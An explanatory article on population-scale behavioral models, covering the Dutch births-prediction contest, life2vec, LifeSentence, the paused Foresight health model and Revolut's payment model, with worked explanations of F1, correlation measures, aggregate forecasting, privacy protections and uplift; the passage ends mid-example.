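# Population-scale behavioral models and their use for mass persuasion and control

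## What population-scale behavioral models are and why their power is disputed

A population-scale behavioral model is a statistical model trained on records of what most members of a large population did, and used to predict what they or people like them will do next. These records, called behavioral telemetry, accumulate automatically as people pay for things, carry phones and deal with the state. Companies already use such data to judge loan applicants and forecast demand, and governments use it to distribute resources and follow epidemics, as Fioretto, Van Hentenryck and Ziani (2024) note in *Differential Privacy Overview and Fundamental Techniques*. Critics fear that an organization that can predict a population's behavior can also steer it, while skeptics doubt that the predictions are very good. The usual safeguards protect one person's data at a time and may do little to limit a model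 that captures what is true of people in general.

### From records to predictions

Banks, card networks and payment apps hold records of who paid whom, how much and when. Mobile operators hold mobility records because a phone has to connect to a nearby mast to work, and the makers of apps and phone software often hold more precise ones. Governments keep administrative records in registers, which are databases with an entry for every resident. The Dutch national statistics office manages registers that cover population, taxes, education, employment, benefits, housing and neighborhoods. None of these sources records what people intend, which makes their decisions harder to predict.

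A model that predicts life events is trained on one group of people and tested on another, using records from before a cutoff date to predict what happened after it. In *Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data*, Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues (2026) set the cutoff at the end of 2020. The input was Dutch register data that seemed relevant to fertility, including people's ages, jobs, incomes, house moves and whether a sister had recently had a baby. Records of medical treatment, prescriptions and healthcare costs were excluded because they were too sensitive. The outcome was whether a resident had a child between 2021 and 2023. The organizers gave competing teams the outcomes for 70% of the country's 5.9 million residents aged 18 to 45 and withheld the rest. The teams used software to look for combinations of earlier events that tended to precede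 a birth, then predicted the withheld outcomes. A ministry or company with such a model would run it on current records to predict births over the next three years.

A behavioral model learns a pattern from one set of people and applies it to another. It usually outputs a probability for each person. Someone must then either pick a threshold to turn the probabilities into a list of names or add them up to get a total.

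### Predicting, persuading and coercing

Individual prediction is a forecast of what one person, identified by name or code, will do, while aggregate prediction is a forecast of a total, a rate or a distribution. A forecaster can test either kind by comparing it with what later happens, but an accurate forecast does not itself change anyone's behavior. For example, accurately forecasting births does not give a government a way to increase them.

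Persuasion changes what people do through messages, offers or design, and leaves them free to refuse. Evidence that it worked requires a comparison with similar people who did not get the message, because a customer a model correctly identifies as a likely buyer might have bought anyway. Researchers call the change that the message causes "uplift". Persuasion also doesn't require predictions about individuals, since showing everyone the same advertisement can work.

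Coercion changes behavior through force, penalties or withholding something people need, and it can work even when the model is inaccurate. A police force that detains everyone its software flags restrains the people flagged by mistake as firmly as the others. A finding about one of these four things therefore does not necessarily apply to the rest. A model can be poor at identifying individuals while its owner is very good at forecasting totals or frightening people.

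### Precision, recall and F1

The best register-based model in the Dutch contest shows how researchers score individual predictions. About 15% of residents had a child. Converted to a group of 1,000 people, the results that Sivak and colleagues report look like this:

| | Had a child | Did not | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model predicted a child | 96 | 79 | 175 |
| Model predicted none | 54 | 771 | 825 |
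| All | 150 | 850 | 1,000 |

Precision is the share of predicted cases that were real, here 96 of 175, or 55%. Recall is the share of real cases the model found, here 96 of 150, or 64%. The F1 score combines the two as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which gives 0.59. It runs from 0 to 1 and is closer to the lower of the two numbers, so a model cannot get a high score by flagging everybody or by flagging only the few most certain cases.

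Accuracy alone would overstate how well the model predicts. Its predictions were correct for 867 people in 1,000, but predicting no births at all would have been correct for 850.

F1 also depends on how common the event is. Suppose only 15 people in 1,000 had a child, and the model identified the same share of them with the same false-positive rate. It would flag about 101 people, of whom about 10 had a child. The same problem affects any model used to predict rare events, such as serious crimes.

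### Why a total can be predictable when persons are not

The model in the table flagged 175 people when 150 had children, so counting the people it flagged would overestimate the total by 25. Forecasting the total is a separate task from predicting which people will have children, and is often much easier.

If one million people each have a 15% chance of some event, and their outcomes are independent, the expected count is 1,000,000 × 0.15 = 150,000. The standard deviation, roughly the typical gap between the actual count and the expected one, is √(n × p × (1 − p)) = √(1,000,000 × 0.15 × 0.85) ≈ 357, or 0.24% of the expected count. About 95 times in 100, the count would land between 149,300 and 150,700. Yet a forecaster could not name one person for whom the event was more likely than not. Individual deviations largely cancel out in the total, and the standard deviation shrinks relative to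 the count as the population grows, because the expected count rises with n and the standard deviation only with √n. The chances need not be equal. If some people have a 2% chance and others 60%, with the average still at 15%, the standard deviation is smaller than 357.

Errors shared by every individual prediction do not cancel out in the total. If a forecaster gives each of a million people a 15% chance of doing something and the true chance is 16%, the predicted count will be off by about 10,000, or 28 standard deviations. A larger population would not reduce the one-point error. A model trained on last year's behavior will make this kind of error whenever behavior drifts.

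A shared shock, such as a recession or an epidemic, is as bad because it moves many people in the same direction, so their outcomes stop being independent. If the correlation between any two people's outcomes is ρ, the variance of the count becomes n × p × (1 − p) × [1 + (n − 1) × ρ]. When ρ is 0.001, which is far too weak to notice between two neighbors, the standard deviation rises from 357 to about 11,300. The 0.24% figure is therefore a best case that real populations will rarely meet.

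An accurate forecast of a total is weak evidence that the forecast required detailed records. Last year's count may predict the total nearly as well, and a random sample of 10,000 people would typically estimate the current rate to within 0.36 percentage points. Full-population records are more useful for small groups, because that sample would include only about five people from a district of 500.

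### What privacy protections leave in place

Consent lets people keep their records out of a dataset. Access limits determine who may use the data and where. The Dutch registers, for example, are open only to vetted researchers at authorized institutions, and the contestants worked in a secure remote environment from which they could not export values for individuals. Removing identifiers means deleting names and identifying numbers, which often protects people less than the data holder supposes. Fioretto and colleagues describe how Latanya Sweeney, then a graduate student, found the Massachusetts governor's medical records in supposedly anonymous data in 1997. At a cost of $20, she matched sex, ZIP code and date of birth against a voter list.

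Added noise blurs the data or the published results. It is the basis of differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any one person's data can change the output. An old survey method, randomized response, shows the principle. Each respondent secretly flips a coin. On tails they answer truthfully, and on heads they flip again and answer yes or no according to the second flip. Suppose 150,000 people in a million have some embarrassing trait. Three quarters of them will answer yes, and so will one quarter of everyone else, which makes about 325,000. The analyst subtracts the 250,000 who would have answered yes if nobody had the trait, then doubles the remainder to get an estimate of 150,000, give or take about 870. A yes from any one respondent raises the chance that this person has the trait only from 15% to about 35%.

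This is why specialists hold that such protections leave population knowledge untouched. Protections that add noise are designed to do so. According to *Guidelines for Implementing and Auditing Differentially Private Systems* (2020), anyone can combine a fact about a population with a person's observable features to infer more about that person, and differential privacy does not prevent this.

Requiring consent limits these models less than one might hope. In the Dutch contest, accuracy barely improved beyond about 100,000 training records out of some 4 million. If 97% of those residents had withheld their records at random, the predictions would have been about as accurate.

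But the claim is too strong as a general statement. Limiting access to the records does keep outsiders from learning population patterns from them. A prediction about a particular person also requires some facts about that person, so someone who keeps those facts private can avoid being scored even though the model exists.

### The dispute over their power

Shoshana Zuboff, professor emerita at Harvard Business School, made the best-known case that behavioral data gives power over conduct. She argues that companies collect more data about their users than they need to improve a service. They use this "behavioral surplus" to predict what individuals and groups will do. In *Surveillance Capitalism and the Challenge of Collective Action*, Zuboff (2019) says they sell these predictions to other businesses that profit from bets on future behavior. Competition then drives the sellers from watching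 people to shaping what they do, because intervening produces the most predictive data. Her example in an interview with Nesta, *Professor Shoshana Zuboff on Surveillance Capitalism Q&A*, is Pokémon Go, a phone game that steered players toward restaurants and shops that had paid to take part. She calls this power "instrumentarian" and distinguishes it from totalitarian power, which works through armies and terror. Her demands have since hardened, and in *They steal our data, they steal our democracy*, Zuboff (2026) calls for abolishing such business practices, as societies abolished child labor and slavery.

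Much of Shoshana Zuboff's evidence concerns what companies set out to do and what they earned. Google's revenue rose from $86 million in 2001 to $3.2 billion in 2004, which is good evidence that advertisers would pay for predictions, but it doesn't show how many people did something they would not otherwise have done. She also objects that the right to decide what to disclose has passed from many people to a handful of companies, and that would be true even if the advertisements hardly worked.

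Skeptics of life prediction point first to its low accuracy. For *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (2020), the Princeton sociologist Matthew Salganik and his colleagues asked 160 teams to predict six outcomes for children and families in a long-running American survey. The best entries were only slightly better than a simple benchmark. Salganik's group later used the same survey's data from birth to age 9 to predict 484 outcomes at age 15, with up to 15,160 models for each (Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues, *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds*, 2026). The median R² was 0.03, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average. A model with a single input scored only 0.01 lower at the median. Some outcomes were fairly predictable, including height (0.62) and household income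 (0.53).

Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues interviewed 40 of the surveyed families to study why lives are so hard to predict. Their 2023 paper, *The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks*, concluded that researchers should expect unpredictability in many tasks of this kind, even with large datasets and complex algorithms. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor presented similar doubts to general readers in their 2024 book *AI Snake Oil*. Kapoor is also a co-author of the Dutch births study.

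These results are solid for what they cover, the prediction of individual life outcomes years ahead. But the American survey is small (Cantrell and colleagues worked with 2,121 families) and contains answers to questions, not telemetry. The results leave open how well registers or newer methods would do. A low R² is also weak evidence about commercial power, because a lender or an advertiser only needs to predict slightly better than its rivals across a million customers, even if it is wrong about a given one.

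Many of the computer scientists who design privacy protections argue that learning general patterns is science and violates nobody's privacy. In *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation*, Bun, Desfontaines, Dwork and colleagues (2021) give the example of a 40-year-old smoker, Mr. S. Medical studies finished before his birth established that smoking causes cancer, so anyone who knows that he smokes can infer that his risk is high. They write that to count this inference as a breach "is to define science to be a privacy attack." Fioretto and colleagues consider a harder case, in which a smoker joins the study himself and his insurer then raises his premiums. They grant that the study's outcome harmed him, but argue that the harm does not come from the use of his data, because the study would have reached the same result without him. *An In-Depth Examination of Requirements for Disclosure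 Risk Assessment* (2023) also concedes that statistical inferences can do harm, but argues against blaming the system that keeps the data confidential.

*Individual Privacy vs Population Privacy* (2010) takes the contrary view. It found that a model learned under differential privacy could predict private information about individuals quite accurately, and concluded that knowledge of a population can itself compromise a person's privacy. Both sides accept the facts but disagree about whether such inferences count as a privacy harm. The smoking example makes it look easier than it is to say they don't, because the finding was public and smokers could act on it. A bank's private model of its customers allows the same kind of inference without giving them that benefit. If the inference about the smoker is not a privacy harm, then better privacy protection will not stop it, and any limit has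 to come from rules about what insurers and banks may do with what they infer.

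## Denmark and the Netherlands: predicting lives from national registers

The power an insurer or a ministry gains from inferences about people depends partly on how often those inferences are right. Denmark and the Netherlands are good places to test this because their registers cover nearly every resident for years, and researchers have trained models on the data.

In the Fragile Families Challenge, an American contest to predict life outcomes from survey data, even the best entries barely beat a simple benchmark (Salganik et al., 2020). But the survey covered only a few thousand families and captured only what people reported when asked. In *Using Sequences of Life-events to Predict Human Lives* (2023), Savcisens, Eliassi-Rad and colleagues argued that dated records on millions of people do better.

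### Turning a life into a sequence

The life2vec model uses Danish register entries from 2008 through 2015 for about six million people. The labor records cover pay, benefits, job type and industry. The health records cover visits to doctors and hospitals, including the diagnosis and urgency. The researchers also had data on education and place of residence.

The team first translated these entries into a small artificial language. Every job code, diagnosis and municipality became a token, the equivalent of a word. The team also divided income into 100 levels and gave each level its own token. A wage entry for a nurse in Aarhus might become four tokens: the job, the industry, the city and the pay. Each event also carries the person's age and the number of days since January 1, 2008. A person's events, arranged by date, form one long sequence, much as sentences form a text.

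Training had two stages. In the first, the team hid some of the tokens and trained the model to predict them from the rest of the sequence. If the hidden token is the nurse's pay, the model assigns a probability to every possible token, and the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to raise the probability of the correct one. The model was also trained to predict whether a sequence's events were in the right order. The records themselves supply the correct answers for both tasks, so nobody has to collect outcomes first. The model is a transformer, the kind of neural network behind today's language models, which processes each item in a sequence in light of the items around it.

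The model was not given the order of the 100 income tokens, but after this stage of training they lined up from lowest to highest in its internal map. Birth years also lined up in order, and the codes for different cancers sat close together. These patterns show that the model had learned the structure of the records, but it was not yet making predictions about individuals.

In the second stage, the team tuned the model to predict one outcome at a time. The model condenses a person's whole sequence into a single list of numbers, and a final step turns the list into a prediction. The list depends on the outcome, so the one for predicting death arranges people differently from the one for predicting personality. To predict a new outcome, the model's owner must therefore tune it again, using people for whom that outcome is already known.

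### Deaths and personality

The main test was to predict who, among people aged 30 to 55, would die in the four years after January 1, 2016. life2vec scored 0.41 on a measure called the corrected Matthews correlation coefficient. The uncorrected version is the correlation between two columns of yeses and noes, one for what the model predicted and one for what happened:

(TP × TN − FP × FN) ÷ √[(TP + FP) × (TP + FN) × (TN + FP) × (TN + FN)]

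TP and TN are the numbers of correct yes and no predictions, FP is the number of false alarms, and FN is the number of misses. A perfect model scores 1 and guessing scores 0. The Dutch births model tabulated earlier scores (96 × 771 − 79 × 54) ÷ √(175 × 150 × 850 × 825), or about 0.51. The correction accounts for people whose outcomes are unknown because they emigrated or went missing.

The meaning of a 0.41 score depends on how common deaths were in the group tested. Suppose a model flags exactly as many people as go on to die. If half the group died, a score of 0.41 would mean that about 70% of the flagged people died, compared with 50% for random flagging. If one person in 100 died, it would mean about 42%, compared with 1%. In both cases, the model does better than random flagging but misses many of the deaths.

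life2vec beat actuarial life tables, a logistic regression and simpler neural networks by about 11%. If that is a relative gain, the best of these scored around 0.37, which suggests that the data contributed more to life2vec's score than the new method did. The model also did better for people with more recorded health events, while the overall length of a record made no difference. Its accuracy therefore probably depended heavily on diagnoses, and a company that holds only payment or location data should not expect the same score.

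The personality results were weaker. The team tried to predict how people had answered four questionnaire items about extraversion in a Danish panel study, such as whether they feel cheerful on most days. life2vec did better than an older type of neural network on all four, but the difference was statistically significant on only two. Savcisens and colleagues credit much of the model's versatility to the dataset, since the older network's predictions also had some accuracy. Data on a person's jobs, moves and illnesses apparently contain a little information about temperament.

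"Using sequences of life-events to predict human lives" concluded that accurate individual predictions are possible when the data are detailed enough. Predicting death is a favorable test of this claim because the records include many of the illnesses that cause it.

### The Dutch births contest

PreFer, a Dutch contest to predict who would have a child between 2021 and 2023, was a fairer test because it compared many methods on an outcome that people partly choose. One entry was a transformer much like life2vec.

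The contest ran in two overlapping phases in 2024. In the first, 147 researchers in 41 teams used the LISS panel, a long-running household survey with more than 30,000 variables, including values, personality, health and plans for children. The panel had usable outcomes for only 1,382 people aged 18 to 45, with 987 used for training and 395 for testing. In the second phase, 12 teams used register data on nearly six million people. The registers link each resident to relatives, neighbors, colleagues and former classmates, and some records go back to the mid-1990s.

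These are the main scores that Sivak and colleagues report:

| Model | Data | Share who had a child | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple demographic model | Register | 15% | 0.19 |
| Best entry (decision trees) | Register | 15% | 0.59 |
| Transformer trained on life sequences | Register | 15% | 0.57 |
| Language model with a tree model's prediction added | Register | 15% | 0.57 |
| Simple demographic model | Survey | 22% | 0.25 |
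| Two questions about intentions | Survey | 22% | 0.64 |
| Best entry (decision trees) | Survey | 22% | 0.76 |
| Best entry without questions about intentions | Survey | 22% | 0.65 |

The same team won both phases with gradient-boosted decision trees, an established method that adds up the predictions of many small flowcharts, each built to correct the errors of the ones before it. The team's register model used about 100 hand-picked variables and the software's default settings.

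The transformer scored slightly lower despite training on far more data, about 19 million life sequences that included information about parents and partners. The language model's 0.57 is even weaker evidence for its approach. That team turned each resident's records into a biography of about three pages and tuned Llama 3.1, an open model, to read it. But the biography included a prediction from a decision-tree model, and the team attributes its score mainly to that. Without the prediction, the language model did worse in the team's tests. A fourth group also reached 0.57, using the average traits of each person's neighbors, colleagues, siblings and cousins.

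Scarce computing time in the secure environment put the newer methods at a disadvantage, and one team dropped a plan to build a neural network for the social ties. More computing power might well change the ranking, but accuracy would have to improve a lot to make births easy to predict. Blending the best models did not help, and all of the top five missed the same 21% of the people who had a child.

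The simple demographic model was better than its F1 of 0.19 suggests. It predicted a birth only for people it gave at least a 50% chance of one, and few people reach that on age, sex, education, partner and existing children alone. Several contestants instead tuned their cutoff to get the highest F1. A fairer comparison ignores the cutoff and measures how often a model gives a person who had a child a higher chance than a person who did not. The simple model did this 79% of the time and the winner 89%. The registers' extra detail improved the predictions, but by less than the F1 scores suggest.

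A score of 0.59 can also be good enough for commercial use. Of the people the winning model listed as future parents, 55% went on to have a child, 3.7 times the usual share, and a company selling strollers would pay for that list. An employer who used it to avoid hiring future parents would be wrong about 45% of the people on it.

A data leak slightly inflated the register scores. Statistics Netherlands identifies some unmarried partners from the children they later have together, so the 2020 data contained a little information about births after 2020. Excluding the people who might be affected lowered the winner's score from 0.59 to 0.58 and the language model's from 0.57 to 0.54.

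### Comparing the survey with the registers

The survey of 1,382 people scored higher in the table than the national records, but this is not clear evidence that the survey predicts better, because the two test groups were different. When someone left the survey early, the organizers could often confirm a birth from earlier answers, but they could not rule out a later one. People without a new child therefore dropped out of the data more often, which raised the share with a new child to 22%. A higher share makes a high F1 easier to get.

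Sivak and colleagues corrected for this by retrieving missing outcomes from the registers. When 15% of the training group had a child, the best survey model's F1 score fell from 0.76 to 0.68. When they also reduced the share of births in the test group to match, it fell to 0.63 (95% confidence interval 0.56 to 0.69). That range includes the registers' score of 0.59, so judging by F1 alone, the survey's lead could be due to chance.

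Because the organizers could link the two sources, they could also have both models predict outcomes for the same 395 people. The survey model did better, even though the register model had trained on about 4,000 times as many cases. The average squared gap between the predicted probability and the actual outcome was 0.09 for the survey model and 0.12 for the register model, and the confidence interval for the difference excluded zero. The survey model had an advantage, since it had trained on the same kind of people, those who keep answering surveys.

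More cases would not have helped them, because the best register model had almost stopped improving by about 100,000 cases. Even when the organizers retrained it on a sample as small as the survey's, it scored 0.50. The only sign that more cases might help came from an experiment in which feeding the register model's predictions into the survey model raised the survey model's F1 from 0.63 to 0.68. When the experimenters limited the register model to variables that the survey also had, its predictions helped only if it had trained on the full four million people, not on 500,000. But the test group had so few births that a handful of people could produce a gain of that size.

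### Why stated intentions did so well

Most of the survey's predictive strength came from asking people whether they thought they would have more children and, if so, within how many years. A model that used just the answers to these two questions scored 0.64, and only 38% of the survey entries beat it.

That figure comes from the group in which 22% had a child. If the answers kept the same hit rate and false-alarm rate in a group in which 15% did, their F1 would be about 0.60. The two questions, which take less than a minute to answer, therefore roughly matched decades of register data, though it would be an exaggeration to say they beat it.

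Part of the explanation is that the answers included "currently pregnant," and a pregnancy in late 2020 was almost certain to lead to a birth in 2021. The Dutch registers in the contest had no medical records that would have shown a pregnancy.

The larger part has to do with registers recording decisions only after people have carried them out, by marrying, moving or changing jobs. A couple can agree to try for a baby in two years without leaving any record. When the organizers removed all questions about intentions, the best survey model's score fell to 0.65, and that of another strong model that could use every recent variable fell from 0.71 to 0.54. Thousands of other answers about income, health, religion and relationships could not make up for the loss. The timing of the births also fits this explanation. The best register model caught the most births in the first months of 2021 and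 fewer later on, as one would expect if it partly recognized couples who were already close to having a child.

This limit is real, but it is unclear how far it applies to behavioral telemetry in general. The contest data did not include purchases, web searches or messages, which may reveal a plan long before it appears in government records. For example, a pharmacy may have a record of someone buying folic acid, which many people take when trying to conceive, while the tax authority has no record of the plan. The contest could not test how much such data would add.

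People's intentions also don't reliably predict whether they will have a child. People who hoped for a child within three years were much less likely to have one in that time than people who hoped for one within a year or two. Some put off trying, some changed their minds, and some never found the partner they had expected to find.

### How much is chance

Sivak and colleagues also estimated the best score anyone could have achieved. They simulated a population in which only age, partnership and intentions matter, everyone sticks to their plan, and every couple that wants a child starts trying at once. Chance determines whether a couple conceives in a given month and whether the pregnancy ends in a live birth. A few couples who want no child have one anyway because contraception fails. The researchers then gave a model all three facts about each person and measured its F1, so that any remaining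 errors were due only to chance.

For the register population, this ceiling was 0.96 if contraceptive failure causes 1% of births and 0.88 if it causes 17%, the estimated share of Dutch births that are unplanned. For the survey, the ceilings were 0.94 and 0.86.

The best register model fell 0.41 short of a perfect score. Luck in conception and pregnancy accounts for 0.04 to 0.12 of that gap, or about 10% to 30%. The rest comes partly from information that exists but was missing from the data, such as intentions and health, and partly from other kinds of luck, because people meet partners, lose jobs and fall ill in ways that no dataset from 2020 could contain. Nobody has managed to separate the two. The true ceiling is probably lower than the simulated one, both because of these events and because real couples hesitate, disagree and change their minds. Better medical or genetic data might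 raise the ceiling by explaining some of what the simulation treats as luck.

The contest is therefore good evidence that today's registers and methods predict births only moderately well, and weaker evidence about what is possible in principle. The score of 0.59 is not necessarily a fixed limit, but the next model is unlikely to close the gap to perfect prediction, since very different methods scored within a few hundredths of one another.

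### A more favorable result from Germany

A language model has since produced results that look much better. *LifeSentence* (Liu, Xi and colleagues, 2026) used a German household survey with decades of data on about 65,000 people. The researchers wrote each life as a list of dated events in ordinary words and tuned Mistral Small 3.1, a 24-billion-parameter language model, to continue the list. They reasoned that such a model has already learned from its general training how an apprenticeship relates to a vocational certificate, so it needs data on fewer people than life2vec did.

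In the basic test, the team cut off a person's history at a random point and had the model predict the next event and the person's age when it happened. LifeSentence got both right 35.3% of the time, compared with 15.0% for the best competing model, a gradient-boosted tree model, and 8.8% for a transformer trained from scratch on the same data. The team describes the gain as threefold, but LifeSentence's accuracy was about 2.4 times that of the tree model.

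Nearly all of that advantage comes from predicting when events happen. LifeSentence predicted the type of event correctly 61.6% of the time, compared with 58.2% for the tree model, a gap about as small as those among the leading Dutch entries.

The German task is also different and mostly easier. The Fragile Families Challenge and PreFer fixed the outcome and the date in advance, and contestants had to predict that outcome for each person. LifeSentence predicts a person's next event, whenever it happens. Many events follow almost automatically from the previous one. People who start military service finish it, and people who start an apprenticeship usually get the certificate. Correct predictions of such events count toward a model's score, whereas PreFer contestants got no credit for predicting that a student would graduate.

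Another of the team's tests is closer to the Dutch one. LifeSentence was given that a certain event would happen and had to predict when, and it was off by an average of 4.23 years. Even with that information, predictions that far off would often miss PreFer's three-year window.

The model was better at producing plausible lives. Liu and colleagues had it generate all the events in a person's life after the cutoff, over 23 years on average. Of all the types of event that appeared in either the real or the predicted future, about five in eight appeared in both. Some of that overlap is easy to achieve, since most people work, retire and eventually fall ill. The predicted ages at marriage, childbirth and death also had nearly the same distribution as the real ones. Matching these distributions is a success at aggregate prediction, where errors about individuals can cancel out, so a pension planner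 could use the predictions even if the model were wrong about most people.

### Foresight: 57 million health records in England

England attempted a model on a much larger scale, but it has produced few results so far. Researchers at University College London and King's College London trained a model called Foresight on the health records of about 57 million people. According to NHS England's *Foresight AI case study*, it was meant to help clinicians, planners and policymakers predict health outcomes following the COVID-19 pandemic. The slides of *UK AI 2025* (2025) list eight training datasets with about 8 billion events, or roughly 140 per person. Foresight predicts the next entry in a coded medical history, much as a language model predicts the next word. King's College London gave hospital stays, heart attacks and new diagnoses as examples of what it could predict, and hoped that early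 warnings would let the health service intervene sooner.

The data had no names attached, and the model never left a secure environment controlled by NHS England, the body that runs the country's health service. Family doctors, who are legally responsible for their patients' data, still objected to the project because they had shared the records for research on COVID-19. The British Medical Association and the Royal College of General Practitioners said they had not known that NHS England was using the data to train an AI model, Pulse Today reported in *NHS England pauses ‘ground-breaking’ AI project following GP data concerns*. Their joint IT committee called for a pause and wanted NHS England to refer itself to the Information Commissioner, the data protection regulator, according to a statement by the Royal College (RCGP, 2025). NHS England had paused the project by June 4, 2025, according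 to Digital Health's *AI project to predict health outcomes paused over GP data concern*.

The researchers knew the data were for COVID-19 research only, since they said so in their own slides. The dispute was over whether a model that could predict almost any diagnosis still counted as COVID-19 research. Removing names did not address this objection, nor did it settle the privacy question. Luc Rocher, a data privacy researcher at Oxford, pointed out that the detail that makes such records useful also makes them very hard to anonymize. Patients who had declined to share their family doctor's records were excluded from that part of the data, but ZME Science reported that the opt-out did not cover hospital visits or vaccination records.

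Much of what is known about the project since then comes from medConfidential, a campaign group that opposes it. According to the group's *The Adolescent Health Study*, the regulator found that NHS England was responsible for the data, not Health Data Research UK, the institute whose researchers helped run the project. According to a paper the researchers released in August 2026, which medConfidential also quotes, they had trained several versions of Foresight, one on the full training set, and calculated first performance figures by the time they lost access. They had not yet asked to take any results out of the secure environment, so outsiders cannot compare Foresight with the Danish or Dutch models.

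The project was still on hold after that paper appeared. medConfidential reports that the government has since loosened the restriction that caused the problem, through a 2026 legal direction allowing other uses of the pandemic data. But its *Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (2026) adds that nobody has submitted Foresight for approval.

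## Revolut and Visa: models trained on payment histories

While Foresight waits for approval, banks and card networks have trained similar models on records they already hold. Payments may reveal some of the plans that don't appear in government registers. The companies use their models to catch fraud, assess borrowers and sell products. They also decide how much to tell outsiders about the models' accuracy.

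The most detailed account comes from Revolut, an app-based bank headquartered in London. In April 2026 its researchers presented a foundation model, a large model trained once on broad data and then adapted to many tasks. *PRAGMA* (Ostroukhov, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2026) describes training it on 26 million user records from 111 countries. The records contain 24 billion events from 25 months between 2023 and 2025, or roughly 920 per person. Unlike the Danish registers, which cover everyone in a country, they cover only one company's customers.

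### How PRAGMA processes a customer's history

Besides card payments and transfers, the data includes what Revolut's customers did in the app, their trades, and the messages Revolut sent them. Each event is a set of labeled fields, and PRAGMA splits every field into a key, a value and a time. For an email to a customer, one field might have the key "Channel," the value "email," and the time Revolut sent it.

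The model uses about 60 keys and 28,000 value tokens. Amounts go into percentile buckets, so the model gets a payment's rough size instead of a string of digits. Common text values, such as the codes for types of shop, have one token each, while rarer text, such as payment descriptions, is split into word fragments. The model also uses the number of seconds, t, between each event and the customer's latest one, compressed to 8 × ln(1 + t/8). A minute becomes about 17, a day 74 and a year 121, so differences in timing are finer for recent events than for old ones. The model receives the hour, weekday and day of the month separately, since wages and rent follow the calendar.

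Three transformers then turn the tokens into a summary of the customer. The profile encoder handles facts such as the customer's plan, region, balance bracket and date of first deposit. The event encoder condenses each event separately into a list of numbers. The history encoder processes the profile and all the events together, so a large transfer can count differently if the customer's salary payments have just stopped. It takes at most the latest 6,500 events, which is why the profile keeps the dates of early milestones.

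As with life2vec, the researchers hid parts of each history and trained the model to fill them in. They hid 15% of tokens at random, 10% of events in full, and every value of 10% of the keys. If all the amounts are missing, for example, the model has to estimate them from the shops, times and other fields. It can use events on both sides of a gap, so this stage does not teach it to forecast. To forecast, Revolut uses past customers whose outcomes it knows. It either adjusts 2% to 4% of the model's weights or leaves them unchanged and fits a simple formula that predicts outcomes from the model's summaries.

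The model comes in versions with 10 million, 100 million and one billion parameters. The largest took about two weeks to train on 32 Nvidia H100 chips, much less computing than it takes to train a leading language model.

Ostroukhov and colleagues call the payment histories "pseudonymised" in one place and "fully anonymised" in another. Only a pseudonymised record carries a code that the data holder can link back to a person, and Revolut needs such a link whenever it uses the model to judge a particular applicant. Removing names from the training data may stop staff from browsing customers' payment histories, but it does not make the bank's predictions about those customers less accurate.

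### Large gains, unknown accuracy

Revolut considers its absolute scores commercially sensitive and published only percentage changes from its task-specific models. These are the results for the billion-parameter version:

| Task | Measure | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Default on credit within 12 months | PR-AUC | +130.2% |
| Default on credit within 12 months | ROC-AUC | +12.4% |
| Opening a message about an abandoned credit application | PR-AUC | +79.4% |
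| Fraud | Recall | +64.7% |
| Fraud | Precision | +16.7% |
| Products a customer will take up | Mean average precision | +40.5% |
| Whether a payment will repeat next month | F1 | +5.6% |
| Whether a customer will be profitable | PR-AUC | +1.8% |
| Money laundering | F0.5 (F1 with more weight on precision) | −47.1% |

PR-AUC averages a ranked list's precision as the list grows to include more of the real cases. ROC-AUC is how often a model ranks a real case above a non-case. Guessing scores 0.5, and the best Dutch births model scored 0.89.

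The percentages are compatible with very different levels of accuracy. No score can exceed 1, so the older credit model's PR-AUC was at most 1 ÷ 2.302, or 0.43. PR-AUC might have risen from 0.05 to 0.12, in which case most of the people flagged would still repay their loans, or from 0.40 to 0.92, which would make default almost predictable. If the older model was at least as good as guessing, PRAGMA's ROC-AUC for credit could be anywhere from 0.56 to 1.

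Most of the improvement in predicting credit default came from the new design and the applicants' own detailed histories, rather than from training on millions of customers. The 100-million-parameter version's PR-AUC was 98% higher than the older model's, but only 13% higher than that of an identical network trained on the credit data alone. That network's PR-AUC must therefore have been about 75% higher than the older model's (1.98 ÷ 1.13 = 1.75).

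*CADENCE* (Wu and Huang, 2026), a paper from the business lender Slope, notes that PRAGMA's modest gain on repeat payments barely changes across a hundredfold increase in model size. The failure on money laundering has a clearer cause, which is that PRAGMA processes each customer separately, while launderers move money through networks of accounts. Revolut's older model also uses links between customers. The comparison was somewhat unfair to PRAGMA, since the researchers did not adjust its weights for this task.

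Two papers from November 2026 give some idea of absolute accuracy. *Antom 3-in-1 Transformer* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a fraud model built at the payments company Ant International and compares it with versions of its rivals on artificial card data from IBM. When each flagged the riskiest 0.5% of payments, PRAGMA's design caught 72% of the fraud and Ant's model caught 83%. On real payments, Ant's model caught only 30% with the same share flagged, so artificial fraud seems to be much easier to find.

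In *EventGPT*, Burakov (2026) trained a smaller model on public data from about 100,000 bank clients, including their payments and phone locations. He notes that Revolut, Visa and others have neither released their models nor tested them on public data. When he used EventGPT's summaries to predict which of four products a client would take up in the next month, the average ROC-AUC was 0.787. Decision trees with 114 hand-built features scored 0.808, and combining the two approaches added about 0.015. This suggests that older methods remain competitive, although it doesn't test PRAGMA directly, since Revolut adjusts its model for each task.

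In Burakov's data, 0.44% of clients took up the most popular product in a given month. With a ROC-AUC of 0.8 and roughly bell-shaped scores, the top-ranked 1% of clients would take it up at about 12 times that rate, which is still only about one in 18.

### Why likely buyers can be the wrong people to message

None of these scores measure uplift, which is the difference between a person's expected outcome with a message and without it, given the person's history:

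uplift(x) = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | x]

Here x is the history, Y(1) is the outcome if the person gets the message, and Y(0) is the outcome if they don't. An outcome is 1 if the person acts and 0 otherwise, and E is the average over people with that history.

Nobody can observe how the same person acts both with and without a message, so measuring uplift requires a comparison group. Choosing the recipients at random is the surest way to get a fair one. Suppose a bank instead messages only its active customers, 10% of whom would finish a credit application anyway, and not its inactive ones, 2% of whom would. A message with no effect would then appear to raise the completion rate by 8 percentage points. Analysts can correct for this if they know everything that influenced who got the message and if some customers of each kind got it while others did not.

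Suppose a bank has a million customers in two equal groups. Without a message, 5% of group A and 20% of group B would act. The message raises the rate by 3 percentage points in group A, but it irritates group B and lowers the rate there by 1 point.

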